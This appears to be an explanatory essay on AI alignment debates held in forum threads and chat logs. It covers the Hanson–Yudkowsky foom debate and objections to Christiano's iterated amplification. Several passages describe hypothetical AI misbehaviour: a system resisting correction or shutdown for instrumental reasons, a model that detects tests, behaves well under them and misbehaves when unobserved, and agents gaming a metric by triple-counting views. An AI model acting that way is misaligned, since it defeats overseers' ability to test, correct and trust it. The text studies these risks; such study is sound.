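# Alignment debates that live in comment threads and long dialogues

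## Where alignment researchers argue and what the arguments are about

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Alignment researchers write papers and books, but they have also done an unusual share of their arguing in blog comments, in text chats whose transcripts they later published, and on social media. Many of the main arguments, and many of the best replies to them, exist only there, because nobody later wrote them up as essays. A newcomer who wants to know how defenders of a view answered an obvious objection may have to find a years-old reply deep in a comment thread, under a post whose title mentions neither the view nor the objection.

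Most of these debates appear as comment threads or logs. A comment thread is a branching chain of replies under a post, and each reply has its own web address. A log is a published transcript of a text chat that shows who wrote each message and when.

### Three linked forums

Most of the conversations took place on three websites or were copied there later. The oldest is LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 as a community blog about thinking more accurately. Anyone can open an account and write about almost anything. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another frequent participant, are both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

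The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. It opened in 2014 with support from the Centre for Effective Altruism and got a new codebase in 2018, according to its own entry, *Effective Altruism Forum*. It too is open to the public, though a moderator checks each newcomer's first contribution.

The Alignment Forum is much narrower. According to the EA Forum's history of the site, it replaced the Agent Foundations Forum and officially launched in October 2018 after a summer beta. Its 2021 guide, *Welcome & FAQ!*, counts several hundred contributing researchers, about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments. The founders thought that journals and conferences had once been the best places for this kind of discussion, but that a forum with immediate publication, reader ratings and easy linking could now do better. They hoped it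 would become "the archive and library of the field".

Only about 50 to 100 members could post or comment on the Alignment Forum without review in 2021. Everyone else could submit a piece and wait up to three days for a decision, or post on LessWrong and hope that a member would promote it. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a researcher says that before the submission route opened, he co-wrote a long survey of interpretability papers that appeared on the forum under his name, but he could not answer comments on it because he was not a member. An administrator replied that the forum accepts almost no applications and prefers to invite people. Under the August 2021 rules, at least, authors could join the discussion under their own posts if a member had promoted them.

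The Alignment Forum's barrier matters less than it seems because the site shares a database with LessWrong. Every Alignment Forum post and comment automatically appears on LessWrong, but a LessWrong comment appears on the Alignment Forum only if its writer is a member or someone there approves it. Readers can therefore find the whole discussion of a post on LessWrong, while the Alignment Forum shows only part of it.

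A writer can publish the same post on the EA Forum and LessWrong with one click, and later edits to the original carry over. But each copy has its own comment section, so an objection on one site may be answered on the other. Each copy has a prompt to look at the other, which participants in *Forum + LW relationship*, a thread from January 2023, say they use. One of them remarks that the commenters on the two sites are often very different people. According to the same thread, cross-posting requires 100 karma (points from readers' votes) on both sites, a rule LessWrong's moderators introduced after a run of cross-posts that its readers disliked.

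The EA Forum and LessWrong may also come to look less alike. In *EA Forum Update*, Etherington (2026) announced that the EA Forum was leaving the code the two sites had shared, citing the software's age and a staff that had shrunk to less than one full-time engineer.

### What a visitor sees first

An upvote on LessWrong means roughly "more of this", and votes from users with more karma count for more. These votes determine the order of comments when readers sort by score. Since 2022, LessWrong and the EA Forum have also let readers vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, which doesn't affect the order. Older threads mostly lack these agreement votes, so a high score on a comment from 2018 may mean that readers agreed with it, or that they thought it was wrong but worth reading.

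Critics in the 2023 thread say that weighted votes encourage an echo chamber, while a defender there calls the system mostly good. The EA Forum also adopted LessWrong's automatic rate limits, which restrict how often users can post if they have low karma or if many people downvoted their recent contributions. The announcement appears in *All of Sarah Cheng's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects a forum staff member's comments. A user objected there that a committed group could use strong downvotes to silence people with unpopular views, and proposed basing the limits partly on how many people had voted each way.

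In November 2018 LessWrong's developers began shortening comments on any post with 25 or more comments. A visitor at first saw 300 characters of an ordinary comment and 1,000 of one with more than 20 karma (*LW Update 2018-11-22*, 2018). After complaints, the developers roughly doubled the default length, lowered the karma threshold to 10 and added a setting to turn the shortening off. Pressing the browser's search shortcut also expanded the shortened comments, though at that time not those collapsed for low karma.

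One of the developers gave a reason for collapsing comments: if every comment is open, a visitor with a minute to spare reads the first couple of conversations and leaves. Writers know this, and a good reply to a badly ranked comment appears low on the page too, so people sometimes attach an unrelated point to the top comment to get readers. A comment's position is therefore a weak clue to what it is about. Several users still hated the change. One said that you cannot really read half a comment, and another that the feature rewards skimming. A third found that links to individual comments failed when the comment was inside a collapsed branch, an awkward fault on a site where a link is often the only way to cite an argument.

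### How a thread differs from an essay

Here is an invented example. Ana publishes a post claiming that developers will notice a dangerous AI system before it does harm, because every system goes through months of testing. Ben replies that a system that can recognise a test could behave well until it is released. Chloe starts a separate branch and asks whether companies in a race will test for months. Ana tells Ben that she and Dev "went over this in March", but gives no link. Two days later, six replies down in Chloe's branch, Ana grants that her claim holds only for systems that cannot tell a test from ordinary use.

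That concession answers Ben's objection, but Ana made it in Chloe's branch. The post at the top still makes the original claim, and Ben's branch still ends with a reference to a conversation in March that the reader has not seen. Someone who reads only the post and the first branch, which is a reasonable amount to read, will think Ana still holds a view she has given up. If she had written an essay on the third day, she would have put the qualified claim in the first paragraph and explained Dev's point.

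A chat log has no branches, but it is hard to follow for a different reason. Messages appear in the order people sent them, so two subjects can interleave, and Ana's concession might come after forty messages about something else.

This happens in real threads even when the subject is trivial. The Alignment Forum's page *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* recommends four introductory series of posts. In the comments, a reader who followed that advice in late 2021 says the first series was a confusing place to begin. Another commenter calls the list outdated, and someone who evidently helps run the site agrees that it needs an update, but the page still lists the same four series.

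Even the participants lose track of context in these dialogues. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* is a general discussion thread that opened in early 2022, just after the last of a long set of chat logs came out. The site has truncated some of its 100 comments, according to a notice above them. Richard Ngo, a participant in the chats, recalled in the thread that he had argued a certain point further "at some point". Matthew Gray, another commenter, looked for the passage and gave his best guess at where its context began. Gray had also quoted a few lines between Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. Shah answered that he had been responding to a different version of the argument, which he had set up in the message just before those lines. Gray apologised for not marking the missing context. If people this close to the material can misread an excerpt within days, outsiders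 should be wary of any quotation from a log. Even Bensinger's index page, *2021 MIRI Conversations*, which lists the logs in chronological order, refers readers to two other posts that came out shortly before the logs begin.

### Research debt and distillation

Such threads leave behind research debt, the work left to every later reader when people publish ideas without explaining or organising them. In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) borrow the idea from technical debt in programming, where a shortcut in the code saves time now but creates more work later. Research debt includes poor explanations, bad notation, and ideas that nobody has properly digested or that somebody has digested without publishing the result.

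The argument is that writing an explanation takes the same effort however many people read it, while each reader has to work to understand it separately. In a group of *N* people who all want to follow one another's work, each person's effort grows roughly as *a* + *bN*, where *a* is the effort of explaining one's own ideas and *b* is the effort of understanding one colleague's. Putting more effort into explanations raises *a* but lowers *b*.

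Suppose, for illustration, that rough notes take 2 hours to write and 3 to understand, while a careful explanation takes 12 hours to write and 1 to understand. If each person writes one piece and reads everyone else's, people in a group of three spend 8 hours each with rough notes and 14 with careful explanations. With six people, both take 17 hours each. With thirty, rough notes take 89 hours each and careful explanations 41. A comment thread may therefore save time for three specialists but take more time than careful explanations would once enough others join.

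The remedy is distillation, which means rewriting scattered or difficult research so that others can learn it faster. Forum users have adopted the term, and LessWrong's *Distillation and Pedagogy* quotes Olah on it. Olah and Carter argue that a good explanation often changes the idea, and that finding one can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. They therefore think a field cannot hand the job to people who do not know the subject. They also doubt that researchers neglect distillation out of bad motives. They say many would like to do it, but it offers no career path and colleagues do not count it as a real contribution.

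A survey from the Alignment Forum's beta period is consistent with this, but with only 34 respondents it is weak evidence. Early users rated how often they wanted to see each kind of post on a scale from 1 to 5. New theoretical research got 4.4, informal discussion of methods and assumptions got 4.1, and attempts to explain or summarise earlier research got 3.7. These users did want summaries, but somewhat less often than new theory or informal discussion.

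### The questions that recur

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. Writers call it hard if it is sudden and soft if it is gradual. In a soft takeoff, people could learn from the failures of weaker systems before stronger ones arrived, but they might get no such practice in a hard one.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. A system that designs bridges and a system that trades shares would both benefit from more computing power, and neither can finish its work if somebody switches it off. A person can accept this claim about an ideal planner and still doubt that it describes the systems people will build.

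Alignment researchers also argue about whether a capable AI must pursue goals at all. Yudkowsky uses "consequentialism" to mean searching over possible plans and choosing those whose outcomes score highest, which is different from the ethical theory of the same name. The dispute is over whether a system could do very hard intellectual work, such as original science, without doing something like this internally.

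Corrigibility is an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. It is harder to achieve than it looks in a system that ranks plans by their outcomes, because a plan in which people stop the system halfway will usually rank low. A related term, pivotal act, means an action that would prevent any later AI system from destroying the world. It comes up when people ask what the first careful developer of a very powerful system should use it for, and how much the developer would have to trust the system to do that.

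The answers depend on one another. Someone who thinks that capable systems don't need to search for high-scoring outcomes has less reason to worry about instrumental convergence, and will probably expect corrigibility to be easier. So participants often look for a crux, a claim that would change a person's position if they changed their mind about it. They don't always find one. Ngo wrote in the 2022 discussion thread that his debates with Yudkowsky had run into different attitudes to very abstract reasoning, which neither side could easily describe precisely.

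### Which exchanges

The exchanges in the following chapters run from 2008 to 2026. Other writers cite them widely, and a substantial part of each argument exists only in conversational form. The chapters therefore leave out disputes that somebody has since written up in full, however lively the original thread was. Selecting by citation favours people who already had an audience, and Yudkowsky took part in most of these exchanges or wrote the text that set them off. It also excludes arguments that researchers had in private documents or in a company's internal chat, which outsiders can't cite but which may have been just as good.

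## The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and the book made from it

In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the future of AI on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Two guests, Carl Shulman and James Miller, wrote three of the posts. People usually call the exchange the foom debate, after Yudkowsky's word for a sudden, enormous jump in an AI system's abilities. Most people now read it in a free ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, by Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013).

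According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong post that checks their predictions, Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive this century and that the economy would then grow very fast. They disagreed about where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky thought a single AI system could improve its own design and pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours. Hanson expected AI systems, their owners and the economy around them to speed up together, because he thought growth comes from many small innovations that people sell and copy.

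Yudkowsky published a well-known short argument for his side of the debate in 1996, when he was a teenager. If computing speed doubles every two years, and human-level AIs take over the research and run on the computers they improve, then the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and the whole series fits within four years. Yudkowsky distanced himself from this argument in 2008. According to Olle Häggström's *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), he did so because nobody can extrapolate the trend in chips forever and because he had come to expect better software to matter more than faster hardware. Häggström, a Swedish statistician, had often used the argument himself and now thinks that was a mistake, because a clever listener can refute it and conclude that the whole idea has failed.

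### The Engelbart objection, post by post

Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help people improve other tools, and sometimes they form a loop in which A improves B, B improves C and C improves A. UberTool plans to spend millions in private, using such a loop to improve its tools repeatedly until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

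The next day Hanson offered a real case. Douglas Engelbart saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that worked on this. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson wrote on 15 November that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should fear a small team of AI minds, or a single one, if nobody had needed to fear Engelbart's team.

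Yudkowsky first answered in the comments, asking what separated Engelbart from the two earlier times something really had taken over the world. He said he did not mean farming or industry, and he probably meant the first life and the human brain. Hanson replied by linking to a post he had written in June.

On 16 November Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor in a field outdoes the others. The gap widens if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows if competitors can copy one another, share standards or need one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted every item and suggested more, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought that recursivity, differences in design and the way gains build on earlier gains together explained why human brains had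 taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AI systems would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

Within five days they had come close to a crux of their disagreement, in the comments under the post "Friendliness Factors". Yudkowsky's full reply, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", came later. In the book, the objection begins on page 6 and the reply on page 166.

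Häggström reconstructs the best answer with some rough numbers. A better word processor speeds up only the writing, which may be 2 per cent of the work in research, so the loop stops almost at once. The thinking that an AI would do may be 90 per cent. But even if the thinking took no time, Häggström objects, the other 10 per cent would remain, and research would go at most ten times faster. Perhaps a cleverer AI would also find ways to speed up the rest, but then better word processors might have helped people do the same. Häggström was not sure that Yudkowsky had conclusively answered this objection. One difference is that an AI could look for the next bottleneck itself, at machine speed, while Engelbart's tools could improve only as fast as his team worked. That makes a faster loop plausible, but it doesn't show that the loop would run for long.

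### Whether one project could keep its lead

Hanson also argued from the history of growth, in which he counted only three innovations that had lastingly changed the world's growth rate: the human brain, farming and industry. Farming and industry created much less inequality between competitors than the first living things did, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily. He therefore expected the next big change to spread too. Häggström objects that three events are too few to extrapolate from, particularly without a mechanism that would make the pattern continue.

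Yudkowsky replied with a dialogue, "Surprised by Brains", in which two observers who have never seen intelligence, one of them a caricature of Hanson, argue about what the newly arrived humans might do. Yudkowsky's point is that unprecedented things do happen. Häggström liked the chapter but was reminded of people who say that critics laughed at Galileo too. The dialogue rebuts the claim that a jump can't happen because none like it has happened before, but it gives no reason to think this particular jump is likely.

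Yudkowsky argued more directly that gains would stay in one place. AI programs of the time could not simply use one another's knowledge. He wrote that even two systems built to the same design would form separate concepts on seeing their first apple, and that their thoughts would from then on be in effect "written in a different language". Improvements to the code would be as hard to pass on. An AI could change its own program far more easily than it could sell the change to a system with a different one, so its gains would stay with it and compound.

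Hanson answered that new technologies nearly always begin in a confusing variety of designs. Some early cars ran on steam, and some mail once travelled through pneumatic tubes. People then find out what works, and the popular designs crowd out the others. Hanson thought the variety Yudkowsky saw at AI conferences was normal for a field with few working products, and he expected commercial developers to try much harder to match standards.

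They also disagreed about what a mind needs most. Hanson thought AI systems learned slowly mainly because they lacked knowledge, so he admired Cyc, a project to type a vast store of everyday facts into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky proposed replacing all the English words in the database with meaningless labels to see what the system could still do. He thought Cyc would keep a little simple mathematics and nothing about the real world. He considered finding the right algorithms far more important, and guessed that a mind about as clever as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even one from 1996.

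The speed of a takeoff depends partly on how much computing power the right program needs. If a desktop is enough, an AI that finds the program can improve overnight. If the program needs huge amounts of computing power, the AI has to buy or steal the machines first, which takes time and which people may notice. Yudkowsky replied that a lot of poorly protected hardware would already be connected to the internet.

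Hanson probably gave the clearest statement of his side in 2014, after reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Intelligence, he wrote, is just the ability to do many mental tasks, each of which draws on many separate mental modules. A project that innovated faster than the rest of the world put together would need much better versions of thousands of modules, while everyone else was trying to improve theirs. Better software helps people write better software, but it helps competitors nearly as much. A project could keep its improvements secret, but then it would lose the income from selling them. Hanson compared the fear of such a project to the fear of someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming, is powerful and involves iron and coal, and imagines a blacksmith forging himself an industry.

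The argument's weak point is its claim that there is no one place to improve intelligence, since Yudkowsky denied this. A commenter under the 2014 post replied differently, arguing that one new idea can quickly reorganise existing resources, as the shipping container did for world trade. The container is a good example of fast change but a poor one of local change, because shipping companies everywhere could use it.

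### An index, a summary and a 730-page book

There were three later attempts to make the debate easier to read. The first was a LessWrong wiki page, edited by Dai and Crowley among others, that collects the posts and sorts them into a prologue, a main sequence, a conclusion and a postscript. It has the same title as the later book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Then, in spring 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, who was running MIRI, asked Kaj Sotala to write a summary and analysis, and Sotala released a draft that November. MIRI published the ebook in 2013 and included the final version of Sotala's summary.

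The wiki page's edit history on the Alignment Forum shows that editors later moved the ebook to the top and added two posts that are not in the book. Hanson wrote one in 2014, and Yudkowsky wrote the other in 2017 about AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go.

The book has 62 chapters. The first 55 are posts from the blog debate: 27 by Hanson, 25 by Yudkowsky and 3 by the guests. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and the transcript starts on page 431. Sotala's summary starts on page 505, and Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report on the same subject takes up roughly the last 150 pages before the bibliography.

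The posts are mostly in date order, while Sotala arranged his summary by topic and covered both debates. A summary by topic can put the Engelbart objection next to Yudkowsky's full reply, whereas someone reading by date must first get through the half-finished exchange about recursivity and some 150 pages of other matters. But a summary by topic has no natural place for Hanson's remark that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity. The remark shows that the two had not yet agreed on what their disagreement was.

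MIRI included only the authors' own comments in the book, with a link from each chapter to the original post. On 13 November Hanson wrote that his UberTool question had drawn "lots of thoughtful answers", but the book has only Yudkowsky's. It prints no comments under the post that introduces Engelbart. Someone may have given a better reply than Yudkowsky's that week, but a reader could not tell from the book alone.

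Some of the surviving comments no longer match the posts above them. Yudkowsky complained about a sentence in "Friendliness Factors", and Hanson reworded it, so the complaint now quotes words that are not in the post. Hanson also added many of Yudkowsky's extra factors to his list, so in the book Yudkowsky seems to be proposing things that Hanson had already thought of.

Häggström read the whole book when it came out and recommended it "warmly - no, insistently" to anyone with above-average academic ability who cares about humanity's future. He found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing through most of the debate. In his view, Hanson mainly extrapolates from past trends, while Yudkowsky combines known mechanisms to work out what they might produce next. He called Sotala's summary competent and fair, but thought it added so little that he couldn't see why the book needed it. That is a natural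 reaction from someone who had just read the full debate and so had little need for a summary.

Another reader, the economist Bryan Caplan, agreed with Hanson in an autumn 2013 Econlib post that superintelligence would come gradually and in many places if it came at all, but he was surprised that Hanson found it plausible.

The book does not name its editor. Häggström noted this in a footnote and guessed that the editor was Muehlhauser. The editor then introduced himself in the comments under Häggström's review.

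### The argument over who was right

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could write a working app from a short prompt, although nobody had trained it specifically to do that. On Twitter, Yudkowsky called this a substantial victory for his model over Hanson's. In a group chat in September 2021, Yudkowsky went further and said that reality had turned out even less like Hanson's picture than he himself had argued in 2008. He said that very simple designs had produced systems that could handle many kinds of task and that improved quickly when developers gave them more computing power.

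He also conceded that an AI might pass human level in some respects without improving itself, and that AI could then stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence. He had told Hanson that rapid gains would come from self-improvement. The concession matters in judging the debate, because the progress he was claiming as evidence had not come from the mechanism he had argued for. It also became part of the background to his dispute with Paul Christiano about takeoff later that year.

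*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong post, goes through the book for predictions that later events could test and considers whose followers would have been more surprised by the following 15 years. Yudkowsky won on Cyc, which modern systems don't use. He also won, by less, on whether programmers would build AI before anyone could scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer. Hanson had thought the brain copy was slightly more likely to come first. Hanson won on whether AI developers would share knowledge and improvements, since most of the field had settled on one type of neural network and an advance in it helped nearly everyone. He also won on the importance of computing power. The computing power used for training had doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, and the post treats this as the main cause of progress. Overall, the post's author put Hanson slightly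 ahead.

Many commenters disagreed. One thought Yudkowsky should get the point about sharing, because developers mostly train each new system from scratch and throw the old one away. Others discussed whether two language models can exchange what they have learned. Averaging their weights can work, but apparently only if the models began from the same starting point and shared much of their early training. On computing power, one commenter thought modern research papers might have helped people in 2008 more than modern chips would have. Another argued that Hanson's admiration for Cyc shows he expected different skills to need a lot of separate engineering, so the success of one general method should count heavily against him.

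The two sides disagree partly because they are scoring different claims. GPT-3 is good evidence that a simple design can achieve a lot, which Hanson had doubted. It is much weaker evidence that one project can get far ahead of the rest of the world, which was the main subject of the debate. The user who did the scoring found it painful to look for clear predictions in 700 pages, and advised readers to ignore anyone who boasts of a good record without naming specific forecasts. A later, harsher reviewer suggested that a prediction may have been no better than astrology if people still can't agree how it turned out.

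Hanson held to his position in later years. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that innovation mostly arrives in small pieces. In *AI risk, again*, written after ChatGPT had alarmed many people, Hanson (2023) set out what a foom would require. A single small venture would have to find one extremely powerful innovation and keep everyone else from using it. The resulting system would have to be far better than people at almost everything important, manage its own enormous internal organisation, and have goals and plans of its own. For the outcome to be a catastrophe, its behaviour would also have to turn against its owners' wishes without their tests detecting the change. He accepted that this was logically possible, but found it "crazy far" from past experience.

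He also thought chatbots were an odd reason to start worrying, because they were so unlike the self-improving agents in the story. Four days later he added a note for readers who believed that systems trained to predict the next word would eventually match people at most things. He wrote that even this would not be enough for a foom, because a system would have to be very good at designing and testing new AI architectures before it could attempt one.

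## Objections to Christiano's amplification proposal, 2017–2018

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued mainly about how fast AI would improve. In 2018 Yudkowsky argued with Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, about iterated amplification, a training method Christiano had proposed for keeping an AI system on its users' side while it improves. Most of the argument is in a critical post with Christiano's replies inserted between its paragraphs, and in the comments under another researcher's guide to Christiano's ideas.

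### How iterated amplification works

The method starts with a person, *H*, and a weak model, *A*₀, that the person can trust. The person takes a hard question, splits it into easier ones, gives those to copies of *A*₀ and combines the answers. This step is amplification. Developers then train a new model, *A*₁, to give the group's answers directly and much faster. Christiano calls this step distillation, though it has nothing to do with rewriting research. The person then works with copies of *A*₁, and the cycle repeats:

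*A*ₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(*H*, *A*ₙ))

Suppose *A*₀ can only add or multiply two numbers. A school wants the price of 3 boxes of 12 pens at £2 a pen and 5 boxes of 10 pencils at £1 a pencil. In the first round, the person works on simpler questions, such as the price of the pens alone. One copy of *A*₀ multiplies 3 by 12 to get 36, and another multiplies 36 by 2 to get 72. After many such examples, *A*₁ can answer "£72" directly. In the second round, the person takes the whole order, gets £72 for the pens from one copy of *A*₁ and £50 for the pencils from another, and has a third copy add them. *A*₂ then learns to answer "£122" directly. The person has only split up questions, and the second round needed three answers from *A*₁ instead of five from *A*₀.

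Christiano hoped that a model trained this way would keep the person's good intentions as it gained skill. Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, says it is a common misconception that imitation alone is supposed to ensure this. Imitation mainly gets each new model started, and most of the safety is supposed to come from rewards. The amplified group rates the new model's actions, makes it explain its reasoning, and occasionally checks an explanation very thoroughly, with a severe penalty for anything subversive. The new model should be stronger than each copy in the group but weaker than the group as a whole, so the group should be able to catch subversive behavior.

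### Criticisms that nobody had written down

In 2017 Daniel Dewey of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy compared approaches like Christiano's with MIRI's main research programme, which tried to work out from first principles how to design a highly reliable agent. He was tentatively 75 per cent confident that approaches like Christiano's were more promising.

Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on alignment research, replied on the EA Forum that Christiano's approach might look better only because it had faced less criticism. He estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion. People at MIRI and elsewhere had apparently looked into Christiano's ideas without writing down their criticisms. Dai was trying to find the difficulties himself, but Christiano seemed to be the only person working on the approach who could answer him.

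Another commenter mentioned having some objections but expected the approach to be useful anyway. Dai asked whether the objections were written up anywhere. He worried that each reader had found a different problem and thought it tolerable, without knowing how many problems the others had found. An outsider would then see many objections to MIRI's programme and few to Christiano's, even if both had equally serious faults.

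Dai saw a possible effect on funding. Open Philanthropy had consulted four technical advisers, including Christiano, about a grant to MIRI, and all four had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. It did not seem to have consulted similarly sceptical advisers about its grant to OpenAI, where two of the four worked. A commenter answered that hardly anyone outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out on MIRI's approach. That is a fair defence of choosing him, but it doesn't explain the apparent lack of sceptical advisers on the OpenAI grant.

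Christiano's own doubts were also easy to miss. Dai found some in notes that Christiano had added to a March 2016 post, and took them to mean that by the end of 2016 Christiano thought his approach was harder than he had previously believed.

Yudkowsky's "Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal" partly addressed Dai's complaint. Yudkowsky wrote it in March 2018, and MIRI published it on its site that May with Christiano's replies. The Alignment Forum has another copy. Yudkowsky warned that he might be criticising a misunderstanding. Christiano's answers to individual objections often made sense to him, but each seemed to make some other difficulty worse, and he could not see one version of the plan that avoided all the difficulties.

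### Whether safe parts make a safe whole

Yudkowsky's first worry was that a group made up entirely of well-meaning people could still do harm. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. Following the rules might produce a conversation in Chinese, but the person could not use it to order a meal they liked. In the same way, thousands of kind people could carry out the steps of a program that none of them understood, and their kindness would have no effect on what the program did.

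He proposed a test case in which the helpers work for one day each, know arithmetic at the start and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that requires a real understanding of calculus. They might do it by running a cleverer program they don't understand, but then somebody would have to make that program safe. The school order does not raise this problem, because the person understands all of it.

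Christiano replied that he was not assuming that a system of aligned parts must be aligned. He thought misalignment came from particular kinds of optimisation. He wanted to build weak agents that did none of those kinds, combine them in a way that added none, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search together, and "then we're back to square one". He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can divide intellectual work into small pieces, and wanted to test this on simple tasks.

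Zhu's FAQ argues for optimism about amplification with a calculation. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ, down to 120, makes progress 100 times slower. Then someone with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in 2,000 × 100³ years, or two billion. Many fast copies of that person might supply that much thinking. But the calculation assumes that the less able thinker is only slower. Yudkowsky suspected that there are ideas such a person would never reach, however many years they had.

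The FAQ also gives a more ordinary example of how a group of agents can go wrong. An operator wants to raise YouTube's revenue. Some agents decide to aim for more views, and others, who don't know why views matter, raise the number by counting each view three times. Zhu describes the general problem as unsolved. At the time, an organisation called Ought was collecting data on how well people could split up tasks.

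### What a model may learn along with the skill

A program can do everything its developers test for and also something they never thought to test for. Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. His example was a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also makes the computer's memory send out mobile phone signals. Developers can easily check that the cube is solved, but checking that the program does nothing else is much harder.

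A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, because it would have only the properties the person had. Yudkowsky found this the most interesting part of the proposal, but he thought perfect imitation was out of reach. It is harder to imitate a particular Go master's play so well that scholars can't tell the difference than to beat him. A system that could imitate a person perfectly would probably be more capable than people, and dangerous, before anyone had made it safe.

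If imitation is imperfect, it matters what the copy gets wrong. Yudkowsky would have been fairly happy with a copy that was exactly like Christiano except slightly less clever. A copy that merely passed for human would guarantee very little, because it might do anything that people can't detect.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his plan did not depend on it. He hoped instead that a stronger overseer with access to the model's internal workings could recognise harmful actions, and that other techniques could find the situations in which a model would behave worst. He wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. His reply makes the proposal depend much less on imitation and more on oversight, which Zhu lists among the agenda's open problems.

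Part of Yudkowsky's criticism concerned the idea, raised in an earlier conversation, of training a million different predictors and using tests to remove the dishonest ones. He objected that this would require a million times as much computation. Christiano answered that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much. He had offered the idea as one of three possibilities and had since become pessimistic about it. Readers who had not heard the conversation could not have known that Yudkowsky was criticizing an idea Christiano had mostly abandoned.

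A commenter under the FAQ sharpened the worry, suggesting that a model might spend 99 per cent of its thinking on being helpful and 1 per cent on working out whether it was being tested, so that it could misbehave when it was not. Christiano proposed giving testers advantages that the model would not have. They could set its internal states directly, search inside it for bad cases, or look for anything remotely suspicious instead of a complete act of sabotage. He thought this might make a bad input much more likely to turn up in testing than in use, but he did not claim that anyone could already do this reliably.

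### The thread under the FAQ

Zhu posted the FAQ on 1 July 2018, and LessWrong's *Research Agendas* page lists it with 74 comments. In one comment, Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano endorsed the FAQ, because he did not want to spend much time arguing with it if Christiano didn't. Zhu's introduction now has a note that Christiano accepts it as a reasonable account of his views, although earlier drafts contained serious errors.

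Yudkowsky then guessed where he and Christiano disagreed. He expected trained models to have "weird squiggles", meaning odd behaviour on inputs that look ordinary, and he did not believe that a complicated recursive scheme would work on the first try with only six months of extra effort. If it could, he wrote, generative adversarial networks (pairs of neural networks that train against each other) would also have worked on the first try. Christiano replied that, according to their inventor, they more or less did work on the first try, on the night he thought of them, but said the point mattered little to his own wider position.

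Christiano's main reply was that amplification didn't have to work on the first try, because developers could experiment on small systems whose failures would not be catastrophic. He compared this to writing a cryptography library, which takes a lot of work at first but can later resist faster computers if its users choose larger security settings. He thought there was more than a one in three chance that alignment is a problem of this kind, and believed Yudkowsky was more than 90 per cent confident that it is not. The comparison works only if large systems fail in much the same ways as small ones, and Yudkowsky's objections were largely reasons to doubt that.

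Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about corrigibility. Christiano thought it had a simple core, and that a somewhat corrigible system would want to become more so. Yudkowsky agreed that a fairly simple core probably existed, but expected training to miss it. He compared training a corrigible system to building a superintelligence that sincerely believes 51 is prime but is otherwise sane. Such a mind may be possible, but almost everything else it learns will count against the belief.

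Christiano answered that Yudkowsky seemed to be asking whether a model that is corrigible in one situation will stay so in a new one. He planned to keep training on new situations, and wrote that he didn't care about that question. When a reader later asked why not, he said "don't care" had been much too strong. He did care how corrigibility generalises, but this plan did not rely on it.

In the most technical exchange, a commenter asked how an overseer that does well only on average could guarantee that a model never fails disastrously, since the overseer might fail on exactly the model that matters. Christiano replied that the overseer would test that same model repeatedly, so an overseer that fails 10 per cent of the time would mean that 10 per cent of the tests fail, not that the model would behave disastrously on 10 per cent of its inputs. The commenter asked more about what such a guarantee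 required, then said the explanations were good enough for the time being and suggested that Christiano post them somewhere easier to find.

Christiano's cryptography comparison, his odds and his explanation of repeated testing appear to exist only in comments, as does Yudkowsky's comparison with 51. One reader asked why the two men didn't spend a weekend together to resolve their disagreement. Another replied that a private meeting might be more efficient, but nobody else would see the reasoning.

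### What happened to the argument and the programme

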